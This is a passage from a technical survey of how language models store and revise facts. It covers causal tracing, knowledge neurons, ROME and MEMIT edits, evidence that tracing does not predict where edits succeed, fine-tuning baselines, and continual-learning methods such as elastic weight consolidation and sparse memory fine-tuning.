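The analysis predicts the largest advantage in deep, narrow networks and in pre-trained ones, whose weights tend to amplify some directions and suppress others. Experiments on linear networks matched this prediction, and a few tests on small nonlinear networks showed similar benefits. The result looks promising for language models because they are pre-trained, but the cancellation applies only to a single example. Oliviers and colleagues note that standard predictive coding has no mechanism to reduce interference between different examples, such as a sentence about Ana and one about Ben.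 An additional matrix can remove this interference within a batch if the batch has no more examples than there are neurons in the narrowest layer before the output, but it does not protect facts outside the batch.

Width may be a larger obstacle. Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026) proved in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* that in linear networks with $L$ layers of width $N$, the relative difference between the gradients of predictive coding and backpropagation shrinks in proportion to $L/N$. The proof covers ways of scaling the weights that keep training stable as the network grows. In the two-weight chain, predictive coding effectively divides the loss by $1 + w_2^2$, which approaches 1 as $w_2$ approaches 0, so the two rules become identical. The corresponding factor in a wide network scaled this way also approaches 1.

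Large language models are usually at least ten times as wide as they are deep. A model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 has an $L/N$ of about 0.01. If the result carries over to such models, prospective configuration would give almost the same updates as backpropagation and lose its advantage. Innocenti and colleagues don't rule out another stable scaling under which the two rules would differ.

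They also found nearly identical gradients in nonlinear networks, including a convolutional network trained on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) and a 12-layer transformer trained to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. Each run lasted only 100 training steps, partly because the deepest models needed up to 100,000 rounds of settling for their activity to converge. The thesis *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) describes training networks of more than ten layers on datasets like ImageNet as the main challenge for such rules. That is still a much smaller scale than language models trained on trillions of tokens.

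## Finding the weights that hold a fact, and whether that shows where to edit

In ordinary training, the gradient determines which weights change. From about 2021, several research groups tried instead to find the weights that hold a fact, then change only those. This approach, called locate-then-edit, assumes that the best place to change a fact is where it is held. The assumption seems obvious, and for a while nobody checked whether it held for individual facts.

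Locate-then-edit methods start only after someone has decided what to correct. An engineer supplies a prompt, such as "Ana works in the city of", and a new answer, "Lisbon". The method then looks for the weights that produce the model's current answer, "Oslo". The model may be wrong that Ana works for Norvik or wrong that Norvik is in Oslo, and the method doesn't determine which.

### Causal tracing

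Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 to find where a fact becomes available inside a model. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe the method with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the normal prompt and the researcher saves its activations. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
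2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors that represent the subject, "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but puts back one of the saved activations. The later layers then compute as usual.

If $v_{(t,\ell)}$ is the saved activation at token position $t$ and layer $\ell$, its tracing effect is

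$$\text{TE}_{(t,\ell)} = p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noised subject},\, v_{(t,\ell)}) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noised subject}).$$

Suppose restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.5. The effect would be 0.499, or 54% of the probability that the noise had removed. Repeating the third run for every position and layer gives a map of where the model carries information about Seattle. In practice, researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once, which blurs the map. Hase and colleagues restored ten layers at a time in the Space Needle example and five in their main analysis.

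When Meng and colleagues averaged over many facts, they found large effects in the early and middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. They took this as evidence that these layers retrieve facts about the subject once the model has processed the subject's full name.

The layer where tracing locates a fact can depend on how the prompt is worded. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location through the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL. The effect peaked at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third wording. An engineer who wanted to edit one layer would therefore have three candidates. The researchers tried only a handful of examples and don't present them as a statistical test.

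### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Damai Dai and colleagues looked within layers for single MLP units that support a particular fact in BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks. Each unit's activation sets how strongly the layer adds that unit's stored vector to the residual stream.

The obvious measure is the gradient of the correct answer's probability with respect to the activation. But if the probability is already close to 1, a slightly higher activation can hardly raise it, and an important unit may have a gradient near zero. Dai and colleagues therefore added up the gradient while the activation rises from zero to its normal value. If $\bar a_i$ is the normal activation of unit $i$, and $P(a)$ is the probability of the correct answer with that activation fixed at $a$, the attribution score is

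$$\text{Attr}(i) = \bar a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\, \bar a_i)}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Since this definition varies only one unit, the exact integral equals $P(\bar a_i) - P(0)$, the probability lost by switching the unit off. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 80% normally and 65% with the unit off, the score is 0.15.

The researchers calculated the scores for several differently worded prompts about the same fact and kept the high-scoring units that the prompts had in common. This removed units that respond only to a particular phrase. They then suppressed or amplified the remaining units and checked that the probability of the answer fell or rose.

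Many researchers have used this kind of check to confirm that they had found the right component. Hase and colleagues point out that although the check shows that changing the component changes the answer, a change somewhere else might work just as well or better.

### The rank-one edit of ROME

In the same 2022 paper, Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to design an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME treats the second matrix of one MLP layer, $W$, as a linear associative memory, which returns $Wk$ for a key $k$. The key for Ana, $k_*$, is the activation that enters this matrix at the last token of her name. ROME finds the new value, $v_*$, by using gradient descent to adjust the layer's output, with the weights fixed, until the model answers "Lisbon". It then changes $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$.

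Infinitely many changes would do this, so ROME chooses the one that disturbs other keys least. Let the columns of $K_0$ be keys collected from ordinary text, and let $C = K_0K_0^\top$, which records how common each direction is among those keys. If the memory's present answers are worth keeping, the best change $\Delta$ solves

$$\min_\Delta \lVert \Delta K_0 \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (W + \Delta)\,k_* = v_*.$$

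The method of Lagrange multipliers gives $\Delta C = \lambda k_*^\top$, where $\lambda$ is a vector still to be found. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of $C$ gives $\Delta = \lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$. Putting this into the constraint fixes $\lambda$, and the edit is

$$\Delta = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}.$$

This matrix has rank one, like the update from a single step of gradient descent in the linear memory, but it also includes $C^{-1}$, which turns the update away from directions that are common in ordinary text.

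In the earlier example, the key for Ana's colleague Ben had an overlap of 0.6 with hers, and a gradient step that corrected Ana's city also changed Ben's to Lisbon. Now suppose that Ben's direction is ten times as common in the sampled text as any direction at right angles to it. ROME still corrects Ana's answer exactly, but only 9% of the correction carries over to Ben, compared with 60% for the gradient step. His scores become 0.91 for Oslo and 0.09 for Lisbon, so the model still answers Oslo for him. If every direction were equally common, $C^{-1}$ would make no difference and Ben's answer would change to Lisbon.

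If the denominator $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$ is very small, the weights change enormously and a single edit can ruin the model. Earlier studies found that this happens when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. Benz and colleagues reproduced it by editing GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold, and both the denominator and the size of the update were about a thousand times outside their normal range. Two groups independently proposed a fix to ROME's implementation, and Benz and colleagues confirmed that it returns these values to normal. So this failure doesn't show that ROME edits the wrong layer.

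The derivation doesn't depend on tracing either. The formula works for any MLP layer, and tracing was used only to choose one. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, the default is layer 6, based on the tracing averages.

### How MEMIT spreads an edit over several layers

MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues published in 2023, extended the method to thousands of facts at once. Exact constraints become hard to satisfy with so many edits, so MEMIT accepts a compromise between inserting the new values and preserving the old ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, write the objective with two adjustable coefficients. Only their ratio, $\lambda$, affects the solution, which is

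$$\Delta = R\,K^\top\left(KK^\top + \lambda K_0K_0^\top\right)^{-1}, \qquad R = V - WK.$$

Here $K$ contains the keys of all the facts to edit and $V$ their new values. For a single fact, the formula is ROME's with $\lambda$ added to the denominator. In the example with Ana and Ben, the denominator is 0.676, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the edit would move Ana's answer 87% of the way to its target. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the edit approaches ROME's exact edit.

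MEMIT also divides the work among several consecutive layers. It first finds a target vector $z$ for the residual stream at the last of these layers, $L$, again at the final token of the subject. It then works upwards from the first layer. If $h^L$ is the current vector at layer $L$, the share assigned to layer $\ell$ is

$$r^{\ell} = \frac{z - h^L}{L - \ell + 1}.$$

With five layers, the edit to the first aims to close a fifth of the gap. MEMIT then runs the model again to recalculate the gap, and the edit to the second layer aims to close a quarter of what remains, the third a third, and so on. If each edit has exactly the intended effect, every layer contributes the same amount. Spreading the edit across layers keeps the change to each matrix small, and recalculating the gap lets later edits make up for what earlier ones missed.

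An engineer using MEMIT edits the same range of layers for every fact. The choice of layers therefore relies on tracing results averaged over many facts, not on a trace of the fact being edited.

### Testing whether tracing predicts edit success

Hase and colleagues tested, one fact at a time, whether locating a fact shows where to edit it. They used 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J completed correctly, so that there was something to locate. Tracing suggested that GPT-J stores many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT usually edit. The largest tracing effects were in layers 1 to 3 for some facts and in layers 16 to 20 for others.

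The researchers then used ROME to insert a false answer, trying nine of the 28 layers. They measured success with the rewrite score,

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{false}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false})},$$

which is the share of the possible increase that the edit achieved. If the false answer rises from 2% to 90%, the score is about 0.90.

Edits at layer 6 worked slightly worse for facts with a larger tracing effect there. They should have worked better if the best place to edit a fact were the place that holds it. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, which corresponds to less than 2% of the variation in success, and it was close to zero at most other layers.

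A regression over all nine layers led to the same conclusion. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so much of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the rest. There was little other variation to explain, so even a good measure of where a fact is held could have added only a little.

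But tracing did no better when the scores varied more. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with MEMIT, with fine-tuning restricted to one layer or five, and on several other editing tasks. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance, leaving over 40% unexplained, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They also found no useful relationship when they scored paraphrased prompts or unrelated facts, switched to GPT-2 XL or another dataset, or located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them.

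### Four altered editing tasks

One possible objection is that tracing and editing were doing different things. Tracing brings back a true answer after noise has removed it, while the edit replaces a true answer with a false one. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four further tasks, some of them closer to tracing. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the five tasks were:

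| Task | Subject in the prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original task) | Normal | Make "Sweden" more probable |
| Tracing Reversal | Normal | Make the model give the answer that it gives when the subject is noised |
| Fact Erasure | Normal | Make "Spain" less probable |
| Fact Amplification | Normal | Make "Spain" more probable |
| Fact Forcing | Noised | Make "Spain" more probable |

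Tracing was almost as uninformative about where to edit when the task was to erase a fact (Fact Erasure) or strengthen it (Fact Amplification) as it was for the original task of inserting a new one. This was so even though erasing and strengthening seem more likely to depend on where the model holds the fact.

Fact Forcing came closest to showing a link. With fine-tuning as the editing method, tracing explained a statistically significant additional 3% of the variance, compared with at most about 1.5% in the other experiments. The noised subject must have made the difference, because results were similar across tasks whether the target was true or false, and whether the edit raised or lowered a probability.

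This makes sense because when noise has removed the information about the university, an edit has to supply it, and tracing measures where supplying it helps. With a normal prompt, the edit has to override information that is already there. But nobody needs to correct a model's answers to noised prompts, and even for those prompts, always editing an early or middle MLP layer worked better than choosing the layer that tracing identified.

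### Why the place that holds a fact may not be the place to edit

Hase and colleagues' main explanation is that tracing finds activations that carry information about the answer, while editing changes weights. Suppose layer 5 retrieves Ana's employer and layer 18 turns "Norvik" into "Oslo". Restoring layer 18's output could bring back "Oslo", although the belief about her employer came from layer 5. The differences Benz and colleagues found between wordings fit this explanation, because rewording a prompt changes the activations but not the weights.

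Activations alone don't explain why ROME works at almost every layer. The researchers suggest that an edit can override what other layers contribute. If the layers that hold the old fact raise the score of "Oslo" by 3 and an edited layer raises the score of "Lisbon" by 8, the model will answer "Lisbon" even though the layers that hold the old fact are unchanged. They hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". They find this surprising because rearranging a transformer's layers usually damages it badly, which suggests that it should matter where information enters.

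Benz and colleagues give an example that looks like overriding. They used ROME at layer 17 of GPT-2 XL to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany, then read the residual stream with the logit lens. In the original model, "South" became the most likely next word only at layer 42. After the edit, "Germany" was already the most likely at layer 24. If ROME had replaced the old fact where the model stored it, the new answer should probably have appeared at about the same depth as the old one. ROME seems instead to have added a strong new signal, which would mean the old fact could resurface, but this is evidence from only one edit.

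A fact might also be spread over many layers or stored more than once. Restoring a few layers could then miss the others, and editing a few would leave copies behind. Hase and colleagues tested part of this by repeating the analysis on facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, so that editing five layers at once could cover every place tracing had identified. The results were nearly identical, so the spread of a fact over several layers can't be the main reason that tracing doesn't predict where editing works. There could still be copies that tracing doesn't detect.

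### What can be said for causal tracing

The case for tracing is stronger for average results than for individual facts. Tracing led Meng and colleagues to the early and middle MLP layers, where ROME works well, with an average rewrite score of 99% at layer 6. Tracing fails to predict which individual facts are easiest to edit, but that may not matter to a developer who needs one setting for every fact. However, ROME scored above 96% at almost every tested layer, so the results would have looked good even if tracing had identified different layers.

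The evidence is stronger that tracing finds the right token. Tracing drew attention to the last token of the subject, and ROME performs better on average when it edits the representation there instead of at another token. Hase and colleagues acknowledge this but would like to see the comparison made fact by fact.

They also limit their conclusion to short English prompts about simple facts, models of up to 6 billion weights, and methods that locate and edit whole MLP layers. A method that finds individual units, or the path from Ana to Norvik to Oslo, might predict edit success better. They think a better understanding of models will probably help with editing eventually. Their result shows that one popular way of locating a fact doesn't show which layer to change.

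### Trying every layer

More recent work has found good places to edit by testing many candidates. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion weights each on 1,000 facts, training one component of one layer at a time. For Llama 3 8B, this meant 160 experiments, with five choices of component in each of 32 layers.

Nearly every choice of weights gave almost perfect success on the edited prompts, including attention in a single layer. This agrees with ROME's high scores across GPT-J and suggests that models can learn a new answer almost anywhere. By contrast, Kaplan and colleagues' model learned almost no new facts when they trained attention alone, possibly because it was much smaller and had to learn far more facts at once.

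The choice of layer mattered more for side effects. The models answered paraphrased questions best after training in early layers, roughly 3 to 8, with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. They best kept general abilities, such as arithmetic and translation, when the researchers trained only one MLP matrix, especially in a later layer. The researchers prioritized general abilities and chose layer 22 for Llama 3 8B, layer 23 for Mistral-7B and layer 6 for Qwen2.5-7B.

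Yang and colleagues conclude that the locations inherited from locate-then-edit research are often not the best ones. Their conclusion depends partly on what they prioritized. The early layers that were best for paraphrases roughly match the range that causal tracing had suggested in GPT-J, so someone who cared most about paraphrases might still choose them. The researchers didn't compare these layers with tracing results in the newer models, so we don't know whether tracing would have found them there.

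Yang and colleagues' other main finding weakens an older argument for locate-then-edit. Many editing studies had found fine-tuning much worse than specialised methods. Yang and colleagues noticed that these studies trained the model on each fact until it had learned it, then moved to the next without returning. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole set several times. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 edits that succeeded with each procedure, for two fine-tuning methods.

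| Model | FT-M, one fact after another | FT-M, repeated passes | AdaLoRA, one fact after another | AdaLoRA, repeated passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.3 | 99.7 | 3.8 | 90.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.1 | 100.0 | 2.5 | 88.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7 | 99.8 | 3.4 | 90.6 |

With the old procedure, later edits overwrote earlier ones. By the end of training with FT-M, Llama 3 gave the new answer for 51% of the first 200 facts and 96% of the last 200. Training on batches of facts, instead of one at a time, also reduced the damage to general abilities. But repeated passes require the developer to keep the old edits and train on them again whenever new ones arrive.

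*Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) had already reached a similar conclusion without trying to locate facts in the weights. Fine-tuning with two small changes, including computing the loss only on the new answer, matched or beat specialised editors when changing many facts at once, though it did only fairly well on single edits. Fine-tuning's poor reputation therefore came partly from how researchers had run it, and beating that weak baseline is little evidence that finding a fact first is useful.

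### How repeated edits damage a model

The analysis by Liu and colleagues suggests that a model may break after many edits because they were made in sequence, rather than because they were made in the wrong place. They applied 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with locate-then-edit methods, either as one batch or as a sequence. MEMIT and a newer method, AlphaEdit, failed after about 2,000 sequential edits, and the model's performance on a general language task collapsed too. Batch editing still worked with all 10,000 edits.

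To explain this, the researchers derived upper limits on the size of the weights. For methods like MEMIT, which calculate each edit without regard to earlier ones, the limit grows in proportion to the number of edits. For methods like AlphaEdit, which take some account of earlier edits, it grows with the logarithm of that number. The researchers' own sequential method gives the same result as making all the edits in one batch, apart from rounding errors. Its limit doesn't grow with the number of edits.

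An upper limit shows only how bad things could get, though the order matches the observed failures. Batch and sequential editing used the same general approach but had very different results, so a badly chosen location is unlikely to explain the collapse. The analysis takes the location as given, so it can't show that the location was a good one. Like Yang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found that how a method combines edits can determine whether it succeeds.

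### Choosing parts of the text instead of parts of the model

The word "localisation" has also acquired another use. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiEdit*, edit models with long passages instead of short facts. A passage contains many tokens, and the editor has to decide which ones should serve as keys. Earlier methods cut the passage into chunks and used the last token of each. ManiEdit scores a possible key $k$ by

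$$S(k) = k^\top \Sigma^{-1} k,$$

where $\Sigma$ plays the same role as $C$ in ROME. It then divides the passage at high-scoring tokens, which the paper calls pivots.

This score has the same form as the denominator of ROME's edit. The smallest disturbance to other answers that achieves a given change in output is inversely proportional to the score, so a higher-scoring key allows an edit that disturbs them less. In the example with Ana and Ben, Ana's key scores 0.676 and Ben's scores 0.1, so making the same change with Ben's key would disturb other answers almost seven times as much.

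Pivot localisation seems to help. Removing it from ManiEdit lowered ROUGE-L on paraphrased questions by an average of 4.62 points. ROUGE-L measures how closely the model's wording matches the target, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding pivot localisation to another method, EvoEdit, raised the score in all six combinations of model and dataset, once by 13.13 points. The comparison was with fixed-length chunks, so other careful ways of dividing the text might produce some of the same gain.

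These results are not new evidence for causal tracing, because ManiEdit chooses tokens in the new passage, while tracing was supposed to choose layers in the model. The score measures how easily an edit can change the output for a key, not where the model stores the old belief or whether that belief is wrong.

Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, also had more success choosing parts of the text. In one of their legal datasets, citations accounted for 81% of the training loss and answers for 5%. Their method gives each type of text an equal share of the loss. For another dataset, they altered numbers and other values in real statutes. Qwen3.5-9B ranked the altered value above the true one in 90.9% of cases after ordinary fine-tuning and 95.4% after balanced fine-tuning. When the model wrote freely, it gave the altered value much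 less often, in 4.7% of cases after ordinary fine-tuning and 19.0% after balanced fine-tuning.

For comparison, Heimann and Jacob trained only one MLP matrix in one layer. They tried six layers and three learning rates on one dataset, and layer 8 worked best. On all three legal datasets, this version did better than the untrained model but worse than ordinary fine-tuning, and much worse than the balanced method.

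This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, who found that training one layer was enough and that training several layers or the whole model performed poorly, but the tasks differed. Yang and colleagues mostly tested short questions and answers, whereas Heimann and Jacob trained on facts inside longer legal texts. Ordinary fine-tuning in the legal experiment also adjusted many layers through LoRA, so it could change more of the model than the one-layer version. The one-layer version may have done poorly because it could change less of the model, rather than because the layer was badly chosen. Heimann and Jacob chose the layer by trial, as Yang and colleagues did, but left out the original one-layer method's limit on the size of weight changes.

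A fairer test of tracing would compare editing each fact at the layer with the largest tracing effect, at one fixed layer used for all facts, and at a random layer, training the same number of weights each time. If the traced layer gave no better results on paraphrases and unrelated facts, tracing each fact would be hard to justify.

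## How a continual learner chooses which parameters to change

A continual learner is a model that keeps training as new data arrives. ROME needs an engineer to name the fact and supply the new answer, but a continual learner gets only a stream of text, so its training method has to determine which weights may change. Most such methods try to prevent catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge during new training, by estimating which weights matter for what the model already knows and protecting them. This makes sense when the new data only adds to the old, but when it contradicts a stored belief, the protected weights may be the ones that need to change.

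### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the best-known method of this kind. They took the idea from the brain, where synapses that are vital to earlier tasks become less plastic. After the network has learned task A, EWC saves its weights $\theta_A^*$ and estimates an importance $F_i$ for each one. While the network learns task B, EWC adds a penalty to the loss. In the notation of *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), the total is

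$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{A,i}^*)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that holds each weight near its old value. The more important the weight, the stiffer the spring.

The importance is the Fisher information. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) defines it for a single weight as

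$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\log p(y \mid x, \theta)\right)^2\right].$$

The derivative measures how much the log-probability of an answer $y$ changes with a small change in the weight, and the average is over the data for task A. The full Fisher matrix also has entries for how pairs of weights act together. For a model with a billion weights, it would have a billion billion entries, so EWC keeps only the diagonal. Estimating the diagonal takes few examples. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, 200 images were enough for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

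The penalty has a justification in probability theory. If the two datasets are independent given the weights, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(\theta \mid A, B) = \log p(B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid A) + \text{constant}.$$

The second term contains everything the network learned from task A. Nobody can calculate that term exactly for a large network, so EWC replaces it with a Gaussian centred on the saved weights, with $F_i$ as the precision (one divided by the variance) of each weight. The penalty is the negative logarithm of this Gaussian. EWC therefore treats a weight with high Fisher information as one whose value the old data already determined.

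High importance doesn't mean the model holds a belief firmly. If a single weight feeds directly into the score for "Oslo" in a choice between two cities, and the old data always gave "Oslo", the derivative is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of "Oslo". Importance is the square of this derivative, so it is 0.01 at 90% and 0.0001 at 99%, and the better-learned fact gets a hundredth of the protection. Dai and colleagues ran into the same problem when they looked for knowledge neurons.

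### When the penalty moves the wrong weight

Suppose that the model's preference for Oslo over Lisbon depends on the sum of two weights, and that the new sentence about Ana requires the two together to change by 1. The first weight carries the old belief and has an importance of 10. The second has hardly any use so far and an importance of 0.1. If the first changes by $a$ and the second by $b$, the cheapest correction solves

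$$\min_{a,b}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\left(10a^2 + 0.1b^2\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a + b = 1.$$

At the minimum, $10a = 0.1b$, so $b$ is a hundred times $a$. The first weight moves by about 0.01 and the second by about 0.99. Gradient descent without the penalty would have moved each by 0.5.

The model now answers "Lisbon", but the first weight, which carries the old belief, has barely changed. If another phrasing of the question uses the first weight and not the second, the model will still answer "Oslo". Correcting the first weight alone would have incurred a penalty 101 times as large. The factor $C^{-1}$ in ROME's formula has a similar effect.

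One argument for EWC is that a weight may be important because many true beliefs depend on it. In the chain from Ana to Norvik to Oslo, plain gradient descent mostly weakened Norvik's link to Oslo, which also changed the answer for Ben. Suppose that ten colleagues, like Ana, have links of strength 2 to Norvik, and that the network has been trained on one example of each of the eleven people. With unit noise in the outputs, the importances summed over these examples are 0.25 for Ana's link to Norvik and 44 for Norvik's link to Oslo. Training on the new sentence with $\lambda = 1$ then lowers Ana's link from 2 to 1.02, but Norvik's only from 0.50 to 0.49. Nearly all of the correction goes to the belief about Ana's employer, and Quine's preference for small disturbances also favours revising that belief.

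That is right if Ana changed jobs. If the firm moved instead, EWC protects the false belief because many other answers depend on it. The correction is also only half finished, since the network still places Ana in Oslo with a strength of 0.50, when it should be 0 given the new sentence.

*Spiking Neural Networks with Continual Learning for Steering Angle Regression* explains that many settings of the weights can solve a given task, so EWC can guide training towards one that solves two tasks if their solutions overlap. Otherwise, it can reach only a compromise. This is always the case for a direct contradiction, because no setting can answer the same question with both "Oslo" and "Lisbon".

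Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning*, analysed simplified networks and found that they forgot most when two tasks had similar inputs but needed different outputs. A contradiction is the extreme case of this. Penalties based on Fisher information helped the networks retain the first task however similar the two were, but such retention is unwanted when a belief has gone out of date.

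*Hidden Markov Neural Networks* makes this criticism directly, saying that EWC and related methods prevent forgetting but can't discard outdated information. It instead treats the weights as drifting over time. In a simple version, each weight's variance grows by a fixed amount between datasets. The importances of 10 and 0.1 correspond to variances of 0.1 and 10. If both variances grow by 1, the correction with the smallest penalty moves the first weight by 0.09 instead of 0.01. But drift makes every weight easier to change, including those that hold permanent facts, such as where Ana was born.

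### Training only some of the neurons

A stricter way to protect old knowledge is to freeze most of the network and train only a chosen part. Clemente and colleagues, whose classifier sorts statements into familiar, novel and dissonant, tested several ways of choosing that part in GPT-2. By a neuron they mean one output of any of four weight matrices in each layer, which gives the smallest GPT-2 about 83,000 neurons. While the model learned a set of old facts, they added up the gradients at each neuron as a record of how much the training had used it. They then compared four groups:

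- Plastic neurons had the smallest accumulated gradients, so the old facts had hardly used them.
- Stubborn neurons had the largest.
- Candidate neurons had the largest gradients for the new facts. The researchers measured these gradients with a backward pass that didn't update anything.
- Specific neurons were candidates that were not also stubborn.

They also tried random neurons and ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model.

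In the first experiment, the model learned 2,000 old facts and then 1,000 new ones that didn't conflict with them. Ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy on the old facts at about 93%. Training only plastic neurons kept it above 98%, even when 20,000 neurons were trained, and training random neurons worked about as well. Training candidate or stubborn neurons caused slightly more forgetting.

However, plastic neurons were slower to learn. In a separate test, the researchers recorded which neurons were most active while a model learned 10,000 facts, then taught other facts to a fresh copy. The copy learned nearly all of the new facts with 8,000 of the most active neurons, but about 40% with 8,000 little-used ones. The neurons that learn facts most easily are thus the ones that already hold many.

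### What contradicting facts did to the rest

In the second experiment, Clemente and colleagues took a model that had learned both sets of facts, trained it on statements that contradicted the second set, and then tested it on the 2,000 old facts, which were unrelated to the contradictions. The table gives the percentages of old facts that the smallest GPT-2 still answered correctly and of contradicting facts that it learned. Each selective method trained 20,000 neurons.

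| Neurons trained | Old facts kept, 10 contradictions | Contradictions learned, of 10 | Old facts kept, 1,000 contradictions | Contradictions learned, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.7 | 100.0 | 18.2 | 99.1 |
| Plastic | 73.5 | 75.2 | 7.7 | 99.6 |
| Stubborn | 44.9 | 100.0 | 18.5 | 99.2 |
| Candidate | 43.0 | 100.0 | 17.2 | 99.6 |
| Specific | 49.1 | 100.0 | 18.8 | 99.5 |
| Random | 68.8 | 94.4 | 23.5 | 99.5 |

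With 1,000 contradictions, the model learned almost all the new answers under every method but forgot at least three quarters of the old facts. Updating plastic neurons did worst, although the model had hardly used them for the old facts. Protecting the weights that hold a fact isn't enough if other weights can still overwhelm their contribution. In the model with two summed weights, EWC likewise corrected the answer by changing the weight that had little to do with the old belief.

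With only ten contradictions, the selective methods kept more of the old facts, but this was partly because some of those methods learned less. Training could also damage old knowledge without teaching the model anything new. When the researchers trained 4,000 plastic neurons on 100 contradictions, the model learned none of them, and its accuracy on the old facts was only 76.0%.

In ordinary fine-tuning, ten contradictions did more damage than 1,000, so the number of contradictions can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps repeated training on a tiny set of sentences is harmful in itself. Training on ten non-contradicting facts under the same settings would help test this.

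The main comparison has a similar gap. The researchers tested the contradictions in a third round of training, but measured the effect of merely new facts after the second. A fair control would use the third round to teach another 1,000 facts that contradict nothing. A third round alone seems unlikely to explain a fall to about 18%, since the second caused a drop of only a few points, but it may account for some of the damage.

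Clemente and colleagues also tried ROME and MEMIT on the same contradictions. With ten of them, ROME kept 89.1% of the old facts and inserted 24.0% of the new answers, while MEMIT kept 96.2% and inserted none. This suggests that MEMIT's settings were unsuitable, since Liu and colleagues found that it handled about 2,000 edits in a row in Llama 3 8B.

### How far the damage extends to other models

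The experiments also covered GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and contradictions damaged unrelated facts in both. When the researchers trained at most 20,000 of GPT-2 XL's neurons, about 3% of the total, it still lost many old facts and failed to learn the contradictions. All three models are several years old and far smaller than today's leading ones. Clemente and colleagues acknowledge that larger models are also harder to test this way, because the 2,000 tracked facts are a much smaller share of the facts those models store.

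Evidence from newer models is indirect. Sun and colleagues found more spill-over from texts with a surprising keyword, and a statement that contradicts a well-learned fact usually gives a surprising answer. But they sorted their texts by surprise rather than by contradiction, and they measured only where a new word turned up, so they did not track which old facts disappeared.

Results from knowledge editing, however, show that contradictions don't have to destroy what a model knows. The new answers in editing tests usually contradict the model's old ones. Yang and colleagues taught models 1,000 of these new answers while largely preserving their general abilities, and Liu and colleagues made 10,000 edits in one batch without causing collapse.

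The two kinds of test also measure knowledge that was learned differently. Models learn arithmetic and translation from enormous amounts of pre-training, whereas Clemente and colleagues' old facts came from a short round of fine-tuning and may have been easier to overwrite. To settle the question, someone would have to train a current model on matched sets of new and contradicting facts, with the same names and the same number of steps, and then test it on facts from its pre-training.

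### Sparse memory fine-tuning

In an ordinary MLP layer, every token uses most of the weights, which makes it hard to change one fact without touching others. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, worked instead with a memory layer, which replaces an MLP layer with a large table of trainable keys and values. Unlike entries in an external database, these are ordinary weights that nobody can read as text. For a token with query vector $q$, the layer selects the slots $I$ whose keys match best and adds up their values:

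$$y = \sum_{i \in I} s_i\,v_i, \qquad s = \text{softmax}(k_i \cdot q)_{i \in I}.$$

The researchers' model has 1.3 billion weights and a million slots in the 12th of its 22 layers. Each token reads 32 slots in each of four heads. Training every slot that a batch reads still caused serious forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as syntax. Sparse memory fine-tuning therefore narrows the choice:

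1. Count how often the current batch reads each slot.
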